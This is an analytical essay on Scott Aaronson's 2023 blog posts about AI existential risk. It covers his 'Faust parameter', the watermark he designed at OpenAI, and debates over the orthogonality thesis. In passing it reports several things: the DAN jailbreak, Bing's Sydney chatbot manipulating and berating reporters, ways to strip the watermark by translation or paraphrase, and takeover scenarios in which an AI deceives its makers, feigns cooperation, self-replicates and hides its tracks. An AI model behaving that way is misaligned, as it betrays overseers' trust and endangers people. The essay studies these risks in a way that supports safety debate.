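# Scott Aaronson's "Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?" and the Faust parameter

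## Who is Scott Aaronson, and what was he asked to explain in 2023?

The American computer scientist Scott Aaronson posted the essay *Why am I not terrified of AI?* on his blog, Shtetl-Optimized, on 6 March 2023. It explains why he does not share the view, common among his friends, that advanced artificial intelligence will probably kill everyone. Twelve days earlier, in *Should GPT exist?*, he had coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, insofar as those questions have answers. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. Aaronson was working on AI safety at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, when he wrote both posts, which is largely why people wanted an explanation from him.

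### From quantum computing to OpenAI

Aaronson is a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, where he directs the Quantum Information Center. He works in computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory any computer needs to solve a problem, and has focused mostly on what quantum computers could and could not do. He studied AI for a year or two in graduate school, around 2000, and then left the field. He told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that machine learning frustrated him because, unlike in quantum computing, he could rarely make clean mathematical statements that answered the questions he cared about.

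Aaronson began blogging in 2005, and many of his readers also read Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than twenty years that AI could destroy humanity. Aaronson followed those warnings but did not get involved. As he explained in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), he doubted that anyone knew what to do now about a machine that might one day decide to kill everyone, though he did not think the danger was impossible. He thinks a science needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory, because researchers otherwise have no external way to find out that they are wrong, and he saw neither in the study of AI risk.

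Two things drew Aaronson to AI safety. The first was the arrival, over a few years, of systems such as GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, OpenAI's text and image generators, which gave safety researchers something to experiment on. The second was a chance exchange on his blog, which he recounted in *OpenAI!* in June 2022. Some commenters had asked what it would take to get him to work on AI safety. He treated the question as an amusing hypothetical and answered that he would need a technical problem, even a small one, that somebody could actually solve and on which he had an unusual angle. Jan Leike, who worked on safety at OpenAI, read the exchange and wrote to ask whether he meant it.

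OpenAI's researchers were thinking of a theorem in complexity theory called IP = PSPACE. It implies that a weak verifier, by asking the right questions, can check the claims of a vastly more powerful prover that it has no reason to trust. A similar approach might let a human check the claims of a superhuman AI. But Aaronson pointed out that the theorem applies only to mathematically precise statements, and nobody has put "the AI is nice to humans" in that form.

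Aaronson took a year's leave from Texas, which stretched to two. He worked mostly from home and kept 30 percent of his time for the quantum center. In *Openness on OpenAI*, Aaronson (2024) wrote that by the time his leave was ending, in the summer of 2024, Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, both of whom had recruited him, had resigned, and OpenAI was splitting up their Superalignment team, to which he belonged.

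### The watermark

His main project was a watermark, a hidden statistical signal in AI-written text that someone with the key can detect. He had noticed that most misuses of GPT he could think of, from faked term papers to mass-produced propaganda, depend on concealing that GPT wrote the words.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the server then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's scheme leaves the probabilities alone and changes only the draw. He described it to Filan in roughly these steps:

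1. For each candidate token i, the server takes the run of five tokens that would end in i and feeds it into a pseudorandom function, a cryptographic formula whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The output is a number r_i between 0 and 1.
2. The model supplies its probability for that token, p_i, as usual.
3. The server picks the token with the largest value of r_i^(1/p_i).
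4. Later, someone who holds the key recomputes r for every run of five tokens in a suspect text and adds up log(1/(1 − r)). A total well above what chance would produce means that the text carries the watermark.

For example, after "The cat lay down on the", the model might give "mat" a probability of 0.8 and "sofa" 0.2, so the exponents are 1.25 and 5. If the function returns 0.5 for "mat" and 0.9 for "sofa", the server compares 0.5^1.25, about 0.42, with 0.9^5, about 0.59, and chooses "sofa". If the function had returned 0.8 for "sofa", the server would have compared 0.42 with 0.8^5, about 0.33, and chosen "mat". An unlikely token is chosen only if the function returns a number close to 1 for it.

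"Sofa" wins whenever its number exceeds the fourth root of the number for "mat". Averaged over all possible values of the number for "mat", the chance of that is 1 − 4/5, or 0.2, which is the probability the model assigned to "sofa". The same calculation works for any number of candidates. So to a reader without the key, each token appears as often as the model's probabilities predict, and the quality of the writing need not fall. Aaronson found that many people thought this impossible until he explained it. A small drawback is that with a fixed key, the same prompt always produces the same text, unless the server mixes in some true randomness, which weakens the signal.

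The detector can compute every r from the text alone, so it doesn't need the prompt or the model's probabilities. In human-written text, the r values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each token adds 1 to the score on average (using natural logarithms). In watermarked text, the winning tokens tend to have high r values, and the average for the mat-and-sofa choice is about 1.38. Over 400 such choices, human text would score around 400, give or take 20, and watermarked text around 550.

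Real prose is harder to watermark because many tokens are nearly forced. After "The ball rolls down the", GPT gave "hill" a probability above 99 percent, and such a predictable choice carries almost no signal. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens a detector needs grows in proportion to (1/δ²) × log(1/α), where δ is the average entropy per token, a measure of how open the model's choices are, and α is the acceptable error rate. Halving the entropy quadruples the amount of text needed, while cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 only doubles it. A list of the first 200 primes has so little entropy that it leaves almost no room for a watermark. For ordinary text, a prototype that the OpenAI engineer Jan Hendrik Kirchner built got a reasonable signal from a few hundred tokens.

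The signal survives light editing, because changing a few words or shuffling paragraphs leaves most of the five-token runs intact. But a determined student can remove it by asking for the essay in French and running it through Google Translate, or by having a second model paraphrase it. Aaronson had no defence against either method.

OpenAI never deployed the scheme. One of the company's worries was that customers would hate it and leave for a competitor, according to Aaronson in *Theory and AI Alignment*, the write-up of a talk he gave in October 2025. Google DeepMind (2024) announced in May of that year that it was watermarking text in its Gemini app, and Google published a method that October, as Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025) noted. Aaronson calls Google's version extremely similar to his own. He also complains that Google has been stingy with access to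 the detector, so the professors who keep begging him for a way to catch cheating are not much better off. OpenAI later announced, in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), that it was adopting Google's SynthID watermarks for images, and it then added audio. On 5 October 2026 it extended the work to text in the European Union to comply with the EU's AI Act.

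Aaronson also proposed using cryptographic backdoors, secret functions buried in a model that only its makers can trigger, as a safety tool.

### Orthodox and Reform

Some of Aaronson's colleagues in AI safety were unimpressed by the watermark. They told him they wanted to stop a machine from wiping out humanity and cared less about undergraduates' term papers. Four ideas help explain their disagreement with him.

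Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers, or humanity, intend. It becomes frightening when combined with superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer. Someone puts a superintelligence in charge of a paperclip factory and tells it to make as many paperclips as possible, and it invents a technology that turns the whole solar system, including people, into paperclips. It does this without malice. Its makers forgot to rule that outcome out, and the list of things they would have to rule out has no obvious end.

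The story depends on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. If the thesis were false, one could hope that a mind intelligent enough to dismantle the solar system would also realize that making paperclips is not a worthwhile goal. Aaronson doubts the thesis in its practical form, and much of his March 2023 post depends on that doubt.

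In *Reform AI Alignment* (November 2022), Aaronson borrowed two labels from Judaism. He called Yudkowsky's doom-centred view "Orthodox" alignment and his own view "Reform" alignment, which he thought a large share of the safety researchers in universities and companies already held. He listed eight differences between them, and the one that governs the rest, at least for his own work, concerns evidence. He wrote that the Orthodox see little point in studying the safety of existing systems, because the dangers of those systems look trivial beside those of a scheming superintelligence, while Reformers think such study is one of the only ways to find out which safety ideas work.

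The remaining differences are mostly about how the danger will arrive and who can prevent it. The Orthodox fear an AI that deceives its makers and goes from seeming harmless to murderous within hours or days, and they expect intelligence alone to let it seize whatever it needs. Reformers worry at least as much about bad people using powerful AI as a weapon. They expect a slow disaster, visible decades ahead, like climate change, and they think a hostile AI would need a power supply, machinery and probably human allies. The Orthodox put their hopes in a few elite engineers, and discuss a "pivotal act", such as worldwide surveillance run by a friendly AI, that would stop anyone from building a dangerous one. Reformers suspect that such an act could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent, and they would rather win over the public and mainstream science.

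The list describes Aaronson's own views reliably, but it is less reliable about the other side's. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress who argued the Orthodox case in the comments under Aaronson's post, accepted four of the eight contrasts as lopsided but basically right and called the other four mischaracterizations. He wrote that Yudkowsky had often spoken of a takeoff lasting about six months, and that the Orthodox would love to have the support of mainstream science but thought it moved too slowly. He added that they know an AI needs electricity and hands, but expect a clever one to get them easily by acting cooperative at first and then using persuasion or hacking. In *Scott Aaronson on Reform AI Alignment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected to the labels altogether, calling them tribal markers that would only deepen the division.

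Yudkowsky had spent years urging everyone who could to work on AI safety, while Aaronson stayed away. Now, somewhat ironically, Aaronson was telling people that "this is actually a good time to get into it", while Yudkowsky thought humanity was almost certainly doomed.

### Early 2023

ChatGPT was released in late November 2022, and by February a hundred million people had signed up. Users soon found that they could bypass its safeguards by telling it to play an unconstrained alter ego called DAN, for "Do Anything Now". Then Microsoft added a GPT-powered chat mode to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, codenamed Sydney internally, told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and explained at length why his wife could not love him as it did. It berated a *Washington Post* reporter for planning to publish their conversation.

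Many people were angry at OpenAI. Some thought it had been too secretive, but most of those who wrote to Aaronson thought it had been too open and had set off an arms race with Google. He noticed that people worried about bias and corporate greed and people worried about extinction, two camps that generally despised each other, were both coming to demand that generative AI be shut down. He replied on 22 February with *Should GPT exist?* He wanted the models to stay, and curiosity was a central reason. That led him to define the Faust parameter and to confess that his own might be as high as 0.02.

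Shortly afterwards he travelled to the San Francisco Bay Area and saw his friends among the rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings and in which fear of AI runs high. They repeatedly asked him why he wasn't more terrified. They also asked how he could defend OpenAI's existence when, in their view, the company had teamed up with Microsoft, goaded Google into the race everyone had hoped to avoid, and used up what little time remained to solve alignment. Aaronson answered that his job there was to make the products safer, and asked whether they would rather he stopped. They said they loved that he was doing it and wanted him to continue, but wondered why he didn't seem "more sad and defeated" about it.

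He answered that question in his post of 6 March, where he also returned to the Faust parameter because some readers had mistaken the risk he would accept for the risk he expected.

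## What is the Faust parameter, and what does a value of 2 percent imply?

Aaronson came to the Faust parameter by imagining what a far more capable language model could tell people. He supposed that a model smart enough to be terrifying would also be smart enough to prove theorems that humans can't. It might prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve, or the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. It might also find the true quantum theory of gravity, or explain consciousness, what preceded the Big Bang, and why anything exists. He asked readers whether, if they were honest, they would like to find out.

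Aaronson granted that he wouldn't want the answers if the whole human race were to die immediately afterwards. He defines a person's Faust parameter as "the maximum probability they'd accept of an existential catastrophe" in exchange for everyone learning the answers, insofar as they exist. He guessed that his own might be as high as 0.02, or 2 percent. The parameter is named after Faust, the scholar of German legend who sells his soul to the devil in return for knowledge.

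The 2 percent figure reflects how curious Aaronson was about AI. He wrote that for a million years humans had been the only things on earth capable of intelligent conversation. Now there was a second, an alien that humans had made, and he was eager to learn everything he could from it.

Aaronson's picture depends on people living to hear the answers, but a machine that can explain quantum gravity might kill everyone before explaining it. He took some comfort in the thought that nothing boring could wipe out all organic life, since an AI able to do so would first have to be very impressive. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), a blogger who writes long roundups of AI news, hoped Aaronson didn't mean that it would be fine for AI to kill everyone as long as it wasn't boring, and pointed out that no one would be left to find it interesting.

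### Three different probabilities

In the February post, Aaronson gave only the risk he would accept. Some readers took the 0.02 for his estimate of the actual risk, and in March he explained the difference. He estimated a probability of around 2 percent that the generative AI race would play a central causal role in human extinction, and a similar probability, "maybe even a higher one", that it would play a central role in saving humanity. Even before AI, he had assumed that the probability of an existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century was far above 2 percent, because of nuclear war, runaway climate change and the collapse of ecosystems. He didn't give an exact number, but he said that AI had certainly not lowered it.

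Aaronson's risk estimate was also 2 percent, the same as his Faust parameter, which probably added to readers' confusion. His example of a confused reader was Mowshowitz, who he said had asked him point-blank why he believed the probability was "merely" 2 percent. But Mowshowitz had correctly described the parameter as the size of the risk Aaronson would take. His complaint was that Aaronson never argued why the risk was so low. It was fair to ask for that argument, because someone who will accept at most a 2 percent risk for the answers, and who wants the research to continue, should either think the risk is below about 2 percent or have some other reason for continuing.

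The two 2 percent figures also refer to slightly different events. The Faust parameter covers any existential catastrophe, including a collapse from which civilization never recovers. Aaronson's estimate covers only extinction in which AI is a central cause. He expected AI to be involved somehow in any future catastrophe, because he expected it to be involved in everything. He compared this with the decline of American democracy, where Facebook's recommendation algorithm may have been necessary for Donald Trump's victory in 2016, but most people wouldn't call it the most important cause. If civilization ends, he wrote, the survivors will sit around a fire and disagree over how large a part AI played. They would be living through an existential catastrophe, but his 2 percent excludes it because humanity isn't extinct. His probability for a catastrophe to which AI contributes must therefore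 be higher than 2 percent, perhaps a lot higher, so the matching figures don't show that he was exactly at his limit.

### What the number implies

Aaronson didn't derive 0.02 from anything, and the calculation that follows is not his. Let the value of humanity's prospects today be 1, let the value of extinction be 0, and let V be the value of a world that has the answers. A gamble with a probability p of extinction is then worth (1 − p) × V on average. It beats leaving things as they are when that product exceeds 1, so the break-even risk is

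p = 1 − 1/V.

If p is 0.02, V is 1/0.98, or about 1.02, so someone with Aaronson's Faust parameter thinks the answers would add about 2 percent to the value of everything humanity has to look forward to.

Whether that is a lot depends on what one expects from the answers. Someone who thought they would double the value of the future should accept a risk of up to 50 percent, or up to 90 percent if they thought the answers would multiply it by ten. A commenter on the February post didn't want a machine to prove P ≠ NP. He wrote that the point of such puzzles is producing the solution, and that people who could only gape at an AI's insights would become something like its pets. For him V is below 1, so his Faust parameter is zero.

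Another commenter asked whether 0.02 was equivalent to two or three Second World Wars, even without counting future lives. The comparison is roughly right, since two percent of eight billion people is 160 million, and estimates of the war's dead range from about 70 to 85 million.

The calculation assumes that humanity gets the answers whenever it survives. If it gets them only half the time but runs the risk either way, the average value of surviving falls to about 1.01 and the acceptable risk to about 1 percent.

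It also assumes that refusing the gamble means never learning the answers. One commenter objected that he hoped to play with neural networks for many millions of years, so holding them back for a while would be at worst a small blip. If people have a 90 percent chance of finding the answers later without the risk, the gamble adds only the remaining 10 percent, and the threshold falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. This adjustment matters more than any other, at least for someone who cares about humanity as a whole. Someone who wants to know the answers before dying has less reason to wait. Aaronson's definition, in which "we should all learn" them, allows either reading.

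The comparison should also include dangers other than AI. Suppose humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving the century without advanced AI. Someone with Aaronson's parameter should compare 0.9 × 1 with 1.02 times the total chance of survival with AI. The two are equal when that chance is about 88.2 percent, so they should accept AI if humanity's chance of survival with it is at least that high, wherever the danger comes from. If AI halved the other risks, from 10 percent to 5, it could carry a risk of its own of about 7 percent and still be worth having. If it instead made wars more likely and raised the other risks to 12 percent, it would not be worth having even with a risk of its own of just 2 percent, because total survival would be about 86 percent.

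This comparison is closer to the reasoning in the March post than the Faust parameter alone is. Aaronson favoured proceeding "with extreme caution" after weighing the chance that AI destroys humanity against the chance that it saves humanity. If the two cancel out, AI leaves the total chance of survival unchanged, and getting the answers adds no risk. Even a person with a tiny Faust parameter should then go ahead. The 0.02 matters only if AI lowers that total chance.

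### Would he bet his children?

Tom Bouely, who commented on the March post, called a Faust parameter of 0.02 "absolutely insane". He wrote that there was so much love and beauty in the world that he couldn't imagine anything worth a hundredth or a thousandth of it. In the terms used above, his V is below 1.001 and his Faust parameter is below 0.1 percent. He asked whether Aaronson would really accept a 2 percent chance of his own children dying in order to learn the answers, since an existential catastrophe would kill them along with everyone else's.

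Aaronson replied that the answers might extend his children's lives by millions of years, or might prevent some more ordinary death. The second point is reasonable, because a parent who looked only at a child's survival could take the bet if the knowledge cut that child's chance of an early death by more than two percentage points.

The first half of Aaronson's reply would justify far more than a 2 percent risk. A million years is about 12,500 lifetimes of 80 years. If each year of life counts equally, that prize would justify a 99.99 percent risk of death, and even a two-in-a-million chance of winning it would justify a 2 percent risk. Aaronson presumably doesn't believe either. So he must value the extra years much less than the first eighty, or have some other reason for stopping at 2 percent, and he doesn't say which. His reply also changes the prize. In February it was knowledge, sought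 out of curiosity. Here it is medicine and safety, which most people want far more than a theory of quantum gravity, but which they might also get from a machine much less dangerous than one that answers everything.

Other critics accepted the 0.02 but disputed whether the risk could be that low. In February one of the first commenters told Aaronson that he was being inconsistent, because nobody could reasonably put the probability that AI dooms humanity below, say, 0.3. At that level of risk, the answers would have to add 43 percent to the value of the future to justify the gamble. If they added only 2 percent, the gamble would lose 29 percent of the future's value on average.

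Mowshowitz took the same position. He liked the idea of the Faust parameter and said that his own would be "substantially higher" than 2 percent. He would happily agree to proceed, as carefully as circumstances allowed, if the risk were under 2 percent. "It would be great if the risk was that low", he wrote, but he found no reason in the post to think so. Aaronson cited this to Bouely as evidence that someone much nearer the Orthodox camp found his parameter fine or even low. Mowshowitz's response does show that a person can fear AI a great deal and still accept some risk. But he and Aaronson wanted nearly the same thing, and both should want to stop if the risk is 30 percent. They disagreed almost entirely about the facts, and no choice of Faust parameter can settle that.

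### Nuclear power and the Kelly criterion

Aaronson's main argument against stopping AI development was an analogy with nuclear power. The activists of the 1970s and 1980s were sure that they were saving the world from meltdowns, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. He argued that they buried the industry in bureaucracy and drove up its costs, which forced the world to burn more fossil fuels and created the conditions for today's climate catastrophe. He added that global warming might turn out to be the only thing holding off an ice age, in which case the activists saved civilization after all. He concluded that nobody should be confident in a detailed scenario about AI, whether utopian or apocalyptic.

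The history behind this analogy is open to dispute. One commenter objected that Aaronson assumed a world with many more reactors would have gone well. Another thought the early activists helped bring about the rules that made nuclear power safe. Still, the analogy shows that refusing a technology can also be dangerous, which is why the 90 percent in the calculation above isn't 100. It is weaker evidence that AI is safe enough. Someone who can't see far ahead has as much trouble justifying an estimate of 2 percent as one of 30 percent.

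The blogger Scott Alexander answered the analogy on 7 March 2023, the day after Aaronson's second post. He accepted the history and added that excessive review had done similar harm in housing. He also agreed that technology in general is a great bet, but argued that a civilization can recover from losing most of these bets because most technologies fail in limited ways. Pursuing a technology that could destroy the world means staking everything, which he said a gambler should never do, even on a great bet.

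Alexander was relying on the Kelly criterion, a rule for deciding how much to stake. Dubach, in *Bet Sizing at the Frontier*, traces it to a 1956 paper on communication channels by J. L. Kelly Jr., a physicist at Bell Labs. If a bet wins with probability p and loses with probability q = 1 − p, and pays b dollars of profit for each dollar staked, the best fraction of one's money to stake is

f = (bp − q)/b.

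On an even-money bet with a 60 percent chance of winning, f is 0.6 − 0.4, so the gambler should stake 20 percent.

The formula comes from maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. A gambler who stakes a fraction f multiplies his money by 1 + bf if he wins and by 1 − f if he loses, so he maximizes p log(1 + bf) + q log(1 − f). Setting the derivative to zero and solving for f gives Kelly's fraction. If he stakes everything, 1 − f is zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no finite prize can make up for any chance of losing.

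For the Faust bargain, p is 0.98 and b is V − 1. At V = 1.02, where Aaronson breaks even, Kelly's formula gives a stake of zero, as it does for any break-even bet. If the answers doubled the value of the future, b would be 1 and the formula would give a stake of 96 percent. But the formula was made for gamblers who can choose how much to stake, and humanity has to stake everything or nothing.

The formula was also made for gamblers who bet repeatedly. *The Kelly Criterion* quotes Kelly's reason for using the logarithm, which was that it "is additive in repeated bets", so the law of large numbers applies. His reason did not depend on how much the gambler values money. Over a long enough series, a Kelly bettor almost certainly ends up richer than someone who stakes too much. But the Faust bargain, as Aaronson defined it, happens only once, because there is nothing left to gamble for after everyone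 has learned the answers to humanity's greatest questions.

*Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* instead bases the Kelly rule on how people value money. Someone who only wants the most money on average should stake everything on a double-or-nothing bet with a 51 percent chance of winning, and do it again at every opportunity. After ten rounds he has about one chance in 840 of having any money at all, but his average outcome is still better than if he hadn't played. If that seems crazy, it is because the value most people place on money is closer to logarithmic than linear.

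On this reading the rule can apply to a single bet, but it is stricter than Alexander needs. If extinction counts as minus infinity, everyone's Faust parameter should be zero, and nobody should accept even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction for any benefit. Worse, a world without AI also has some chance of ending, so both choices come out at minus infinity and the rule can't rank them. Someone who wanted only to keep humanity alive would have to go back to comparing the total chance of survival with and without AI, and might find that it is higher with AI.

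Alexander's warning applies more strongly to a series of gambles. If a civilization accepts a 2 percent risk with each new generation of AI, its chance of surviving 34 generations is 0.98^34, or about 50 percent, and its chance of surviving 100 is 13 percent. A company that releases increasingly powerful models, and judges the risk just about tolerable each time, could take on a total risk many times a Faust parameter of 0.02 without exceeding it on any single release. Each of 34 releases could carry a risk of only about 0.06 percent if the total risk were to stay at 2 percent. Aaronson's definition supports this stricter reading, because it sets one probability against all of the answers together.

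### One person's threshold, eight billion people

Aaronson's parameter is the largest risk to everybody that one person would accept, whereas Faust in the legend bargains with his own soul. Aaronson offered it as a confession, not as a proposed policy, but many of his correspondents thought the company he was working for was already taking the risk on their behalf.

People's limits are bound to differ, and the limit for humanity as a whole depends on how one combines them. Suppose a third of humanity would accept a 10 percent risk, a third 2 percent, and a third none. The average limit is 4 percent and the median is 2 percent, but if everyone has a veto, the limit is zero. A complexity theorist who has wondered about P ≠ NP for decades also gains more from the bargain than someone who has never heard of the problem, though both die if the bargain goes wrong.

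Aaronson addressed the related question of who gave OpenAI and Google the right to release language models to an unsuspecting world. He asked in return who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power and cars, and by what right anyone would take generative AI away now that people had seen what it could do. His reply is a good defence of ChatGPT as it was in February 2023, when by his count it had killed nobody, but a poor defence of the Faust bargain, because the people who built printing presses weren't asking their neighbours to accept a 2 percent chance of extinction.

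Little evidence from early 2023 suggested that the public would have agreed to such terms. Mowshowitz cited a Monmouth University poll in which 9 percent of Americans thought AI would do more good than harm, down from 20 percent in 1987. But people were mostly worried about dangers like face recognition and faked essays, so the poll is weak evidence about what risk of extinction they would accept, and in exchange for what benefits.

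## Why was he not terrified, and do his reasons hold up?

Aaronson did not calculate his 2 percent estimate of the risk. In the March post he warned that if anyone asked for its basis, he might have to fall back on "made-up numbers with no further justification". He spent most of the post explaining why the usual argument for doom didn't persuade him. He gave an emotional reason, a division of the future into two cases, a philosophical argument backed by history, and an observation about how GPT behaves. These reasons vary a lot in quality, and commenters quickly found the weak points.

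### The alien and the bully

Aaronson first asked himself whether he was too much of an academic conformist to endorse a strange idea. He thought not, because he had written things on his blog that were much more likely to get him into trouble. Then he had what he called an epiphany. He restated the doom argument in words a medieval peasant could follow. In this version, an alien is about to become much smarter than us, its friendliness so far proves nothing because it may be biding its time, and unless we can shackle it, we should destroy it before it destroys us.

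Aaronson's friends wanted him to fear an AI for being alien and clever, before it had hurt anyone, and maybe to unplug it "using the physical muscles that I have and it lacks". This reminded him of the bullies who stuff nerds into lockers, the Maoists who sent intellectuals to work in the fields, and antisemites throughout history. He had spent his childhood fighting bullies and school administrators, and got away from both by leaving high school and starting college at 15. His parents told him that they had children "in order not to give Hitler what he wanted". When he later met people smarter than himself, he made a point of befriending and learning from them.

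He called this an emotional answer to an emotional question, and he expected that Yudkowsky could easily list thirty differences between the two cases. It convincingly explains why he isn't frightened, but it is a poor reason for anyone else to be calm. Antisemites believed lies about Jews, but a fear that resembles a prejudice can still be correct, and whether a superintelligence would kill people depends on the machine. Yudkowsky and his allies also fear AI because nobody knows how to choose its goals, not only because it is alien and smart. The analogy also treats humans as the stronger side, but in the scenario they worry about, humans would be in the nerd's position.

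A commenter called dankane made the best objection. He wrote that part of alignment is choosing carefully which AIs to create, and that this is more like deciding not to have children than like bullying a nerd. Aaronson accepted the point but added that preventing nerds from existing also seems bad, and that the Nazis would still have been evil if they had "merely" sterilized Jews. Dankane replied that sterilization takes away other people's freedom to have children, so the right comparison is with a couple who choose to have none. Aaronson later told another commenter that he wholeheartedly endorsed every person's and company's right not to create a superintelligence. He joked that the right should extend to someone who has written the code but not yet run it.

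So the charge of bullying doesn't apply to a company that decides to stop. A law that made every company stop would be closer to Aaronson's comparison, because it would restrict other people's freedom to create. But having children doesn't put everyone else's lives at risk, so the comparison doesn't rule out such a law either.

### Tool or individual?

Aaronson thought it "entirely plausible" that AI would transform civilization through tools that could no more plot against people than Windows 11 can. AI safety would then resemble aviation safety or cybersecurity. If it instead became a desperate war against a godlike alien, he didn't yet know whose side he would be on, and he wanted to hear the alien's side of the story first.

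In the comments, Aaronson explained that he was answering people who regard current safety research as a fig leaf. If AI remains a tool, alignment is a technical problem that researchers can make progress on now. If people can only make sense of AIs as individuals, alignment becomes more of a philosophical problem, and his musings about bullies become relevant.

This division leaves out the case that worries many people most, a program that makes plans and resists interference but has no inner life. Such a program would be much more dangerous than a spreadsheet, and it might have no side of the story to tell. Aaronson knew AI was moving in this direction. He told Filan that GPT lacked a motivational system and only played whatever role a user gave it. But he also said that language models would have to act more on their own to be really useful, for example by sending emails and responding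 to the replies.

He also told Filan what would change his mind. He would be more scared once an AI deceived humans for a purpose of its own, copied itself over the internet and covered its tracks. He would be less scared if AI systems grew more powerful but were still clearly tools, like Microsoft Excel. These tests are more useful than the division because people can apply them without first deciding whether a machine is somebody.

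On the question of sides, a commenter called hnau asked why an intelligence that understood literally everything should be even slightly compatible with Aaronson's values. Aaronson replied that if such an intelligence concluded that he shouldn't exist, then perhaps he should want not to exist, or at least "want to want" it. Hnau said he would keep fighting for his life regardless.

Aaronson's reply makes sense only if understanding everything includes understanding what ought to exist. That is a form of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. He describes himself as "just enough of a moral realist" to think an AI that pursued wisdom wouldn't harvest the iron from human blood to make paperclips. But a machine could know every moral truth and not care about any of them, as the orthogonality thesis allows.

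### The Pretty Large Angle Thesis

The orthogonality thesis treats intelligence and goals as independent, like two roads that meet at a right angle, where driving along one takes you no distance in the direction of the other. Aaronson wrote that he believed at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", because he thinks that greater intelligence tends to bring somewhat better goals. Similarly, if the roads met at 80 degrees, driving a mile along one would take you about 300 yards in the direction of the other.

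He granted that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some people with IQs of 180 have mastered science and literature but now care mostly about heroin. But he called that "a nontrivial achievement", because it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals so completely. He found it odd that a paperclip maximizer would master moral philosophy to deceive people more effectively, but never use it to question its own directive.

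His main argument was about education. He wrote that anyone who accepts the practical version of the thesis can't regard knowledge and enlightenment as instruments for moral betterment, because they would only make bad people more effective. He does regard them that way. He admitted that the world would be better if A. Q. Khan had never learned to build nuclear weapons, but argued that education has on the whole improved people's goals as well as their powers, and that it helped bring about the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an essay that disputes the thesis, uses his sentence about knowledge and enlightenment as its epigraph.

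Joshua Zelinsky, another commenter, correctly objected that education may improve humans because of how human brains are set up, so its effect on them isn't evidence about minds in general. A person can therefore believe both that education improves people and that the orthogonality thesis is true.

Yudkowsky made the same objection in the comments and took it further. He pointed out that all of Aaronson's evidence comes from humans, who share most of their emotions and desires and, more recently, much of their culture. He added that a paperclip maximizer could reflect on itself as much as anyone, but that there are "multiple fixpoints of reflection", meaning different sets of goals that a mind would keep after examining them. Someone who values kindness will probably decide that it would be unkind to stop valuing it. A paperclip maximizer will likewise notice that there would be fewer paperclips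 if it stopped wanting them, so it will keep that goal however often it questions it.

Yudkowsky also referred Aaronson back to a longer write-up, Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, which compares an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake with a superintelligence that somebody pays to make them. The paid one can think clearly while making paperclips. The thesis would be false if the agent that wants paperclips had to be less intelligent because it needed some mental defect to keep it from noticing that they are pointless. Aaronson's puzzlement about the directive suggests that he suspected such a defect, but he gave no argument for it, and Yudkowsky's point about fixpoints explains how a mind could do without one.

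Aaronson replied that he had never denied that paperclip-maximizing superintelligences were possible. If that was the whole thesis, he was "fully on board with it". His claim was only about the minds that people are likely, or able, to design. He expected these to be more like GPT, which learns about the world and what it ought to do in it "as part of the same package".

With this he accepted the thesis as philosophers usually state it, since Nick Bostrom's version is about which minds are possible. His remaining objection is about training, which is what matters for the risk. Most possible arrangements of bricks would make a useless house, but most houses stand because builders don't arrange bricks at random. Neither side made its case about training in the thread. Yudkowsky's side needs to show that training tends to produce goals that are bad for people, while Aaronson needs to show that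 it dependably produces good ones, since a slight tendency, an angle of 80 degrees rather than 90, would be little comfort.

Aaronson thought the real disagreement was about method. He was "a few orders of magnitude more pessimistic" than Yudkowsky about how much anyone could learn about future AIs by sitting and thinking. Dankane asked why, in that case, he was acting as if he had learned so much from his own introspection. Aaronson answered that he was far from confident, and that his analogies "merely" lowered the probability that AI destroys the world until he couldn't say how it compared with the probability that AI saves it. Dankane replied that one human example, even a favourable one, can't justify anything near 98 percent confidence.

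Dankane was right that the analogy can't support that much, but it didn't have to support all of it. Aaronson told other commenters that he had never expressed confidence that AI would become superintelligent. If he thought there was a 20 percent chance of superintelligent machines with minds of their own, and a 10 percent chance that such machines would wipe out humanity, the overall risk would also be 2 percent. But he gave no such breakdown, so readers can't tell how much of his calm came from doubting that superintelligence would arrive and how much from expecting it to be decent.

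### The war as a test

Aaronson called the Second World War "a gargantuan, civilization-scale test of the Orthogonality Thesis". He considered the Nazis' professors mostly second-raters who resented better scientists, with Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions. The Allies had von Neumann, Fermi, Turing and dozens more. He thought the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted the smarter and more thoughtful people, and he said this was perhaps his best reason for optimism.

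A commenter called Noah pointed out that the Red Army did by far the largest share of the fighting against the Nazis. It fought for Stalin, who purged intellectuals almost without limit, and the Soviet Union was one of the war's biggest winners. If the war tested whether morality and intelligence go together, a large part of the winning side counts as evidence against the idea.

The argument has another problem even if we consider only the scientists. Many of them worked for the Allies because Hitler had driven them out of Europe, which shows at best that decent societies attract clever people. Aaronson needed to show that becoming cleverer makes a mind more decent, because only that would be a reason to be less afraid of a superintelligence.

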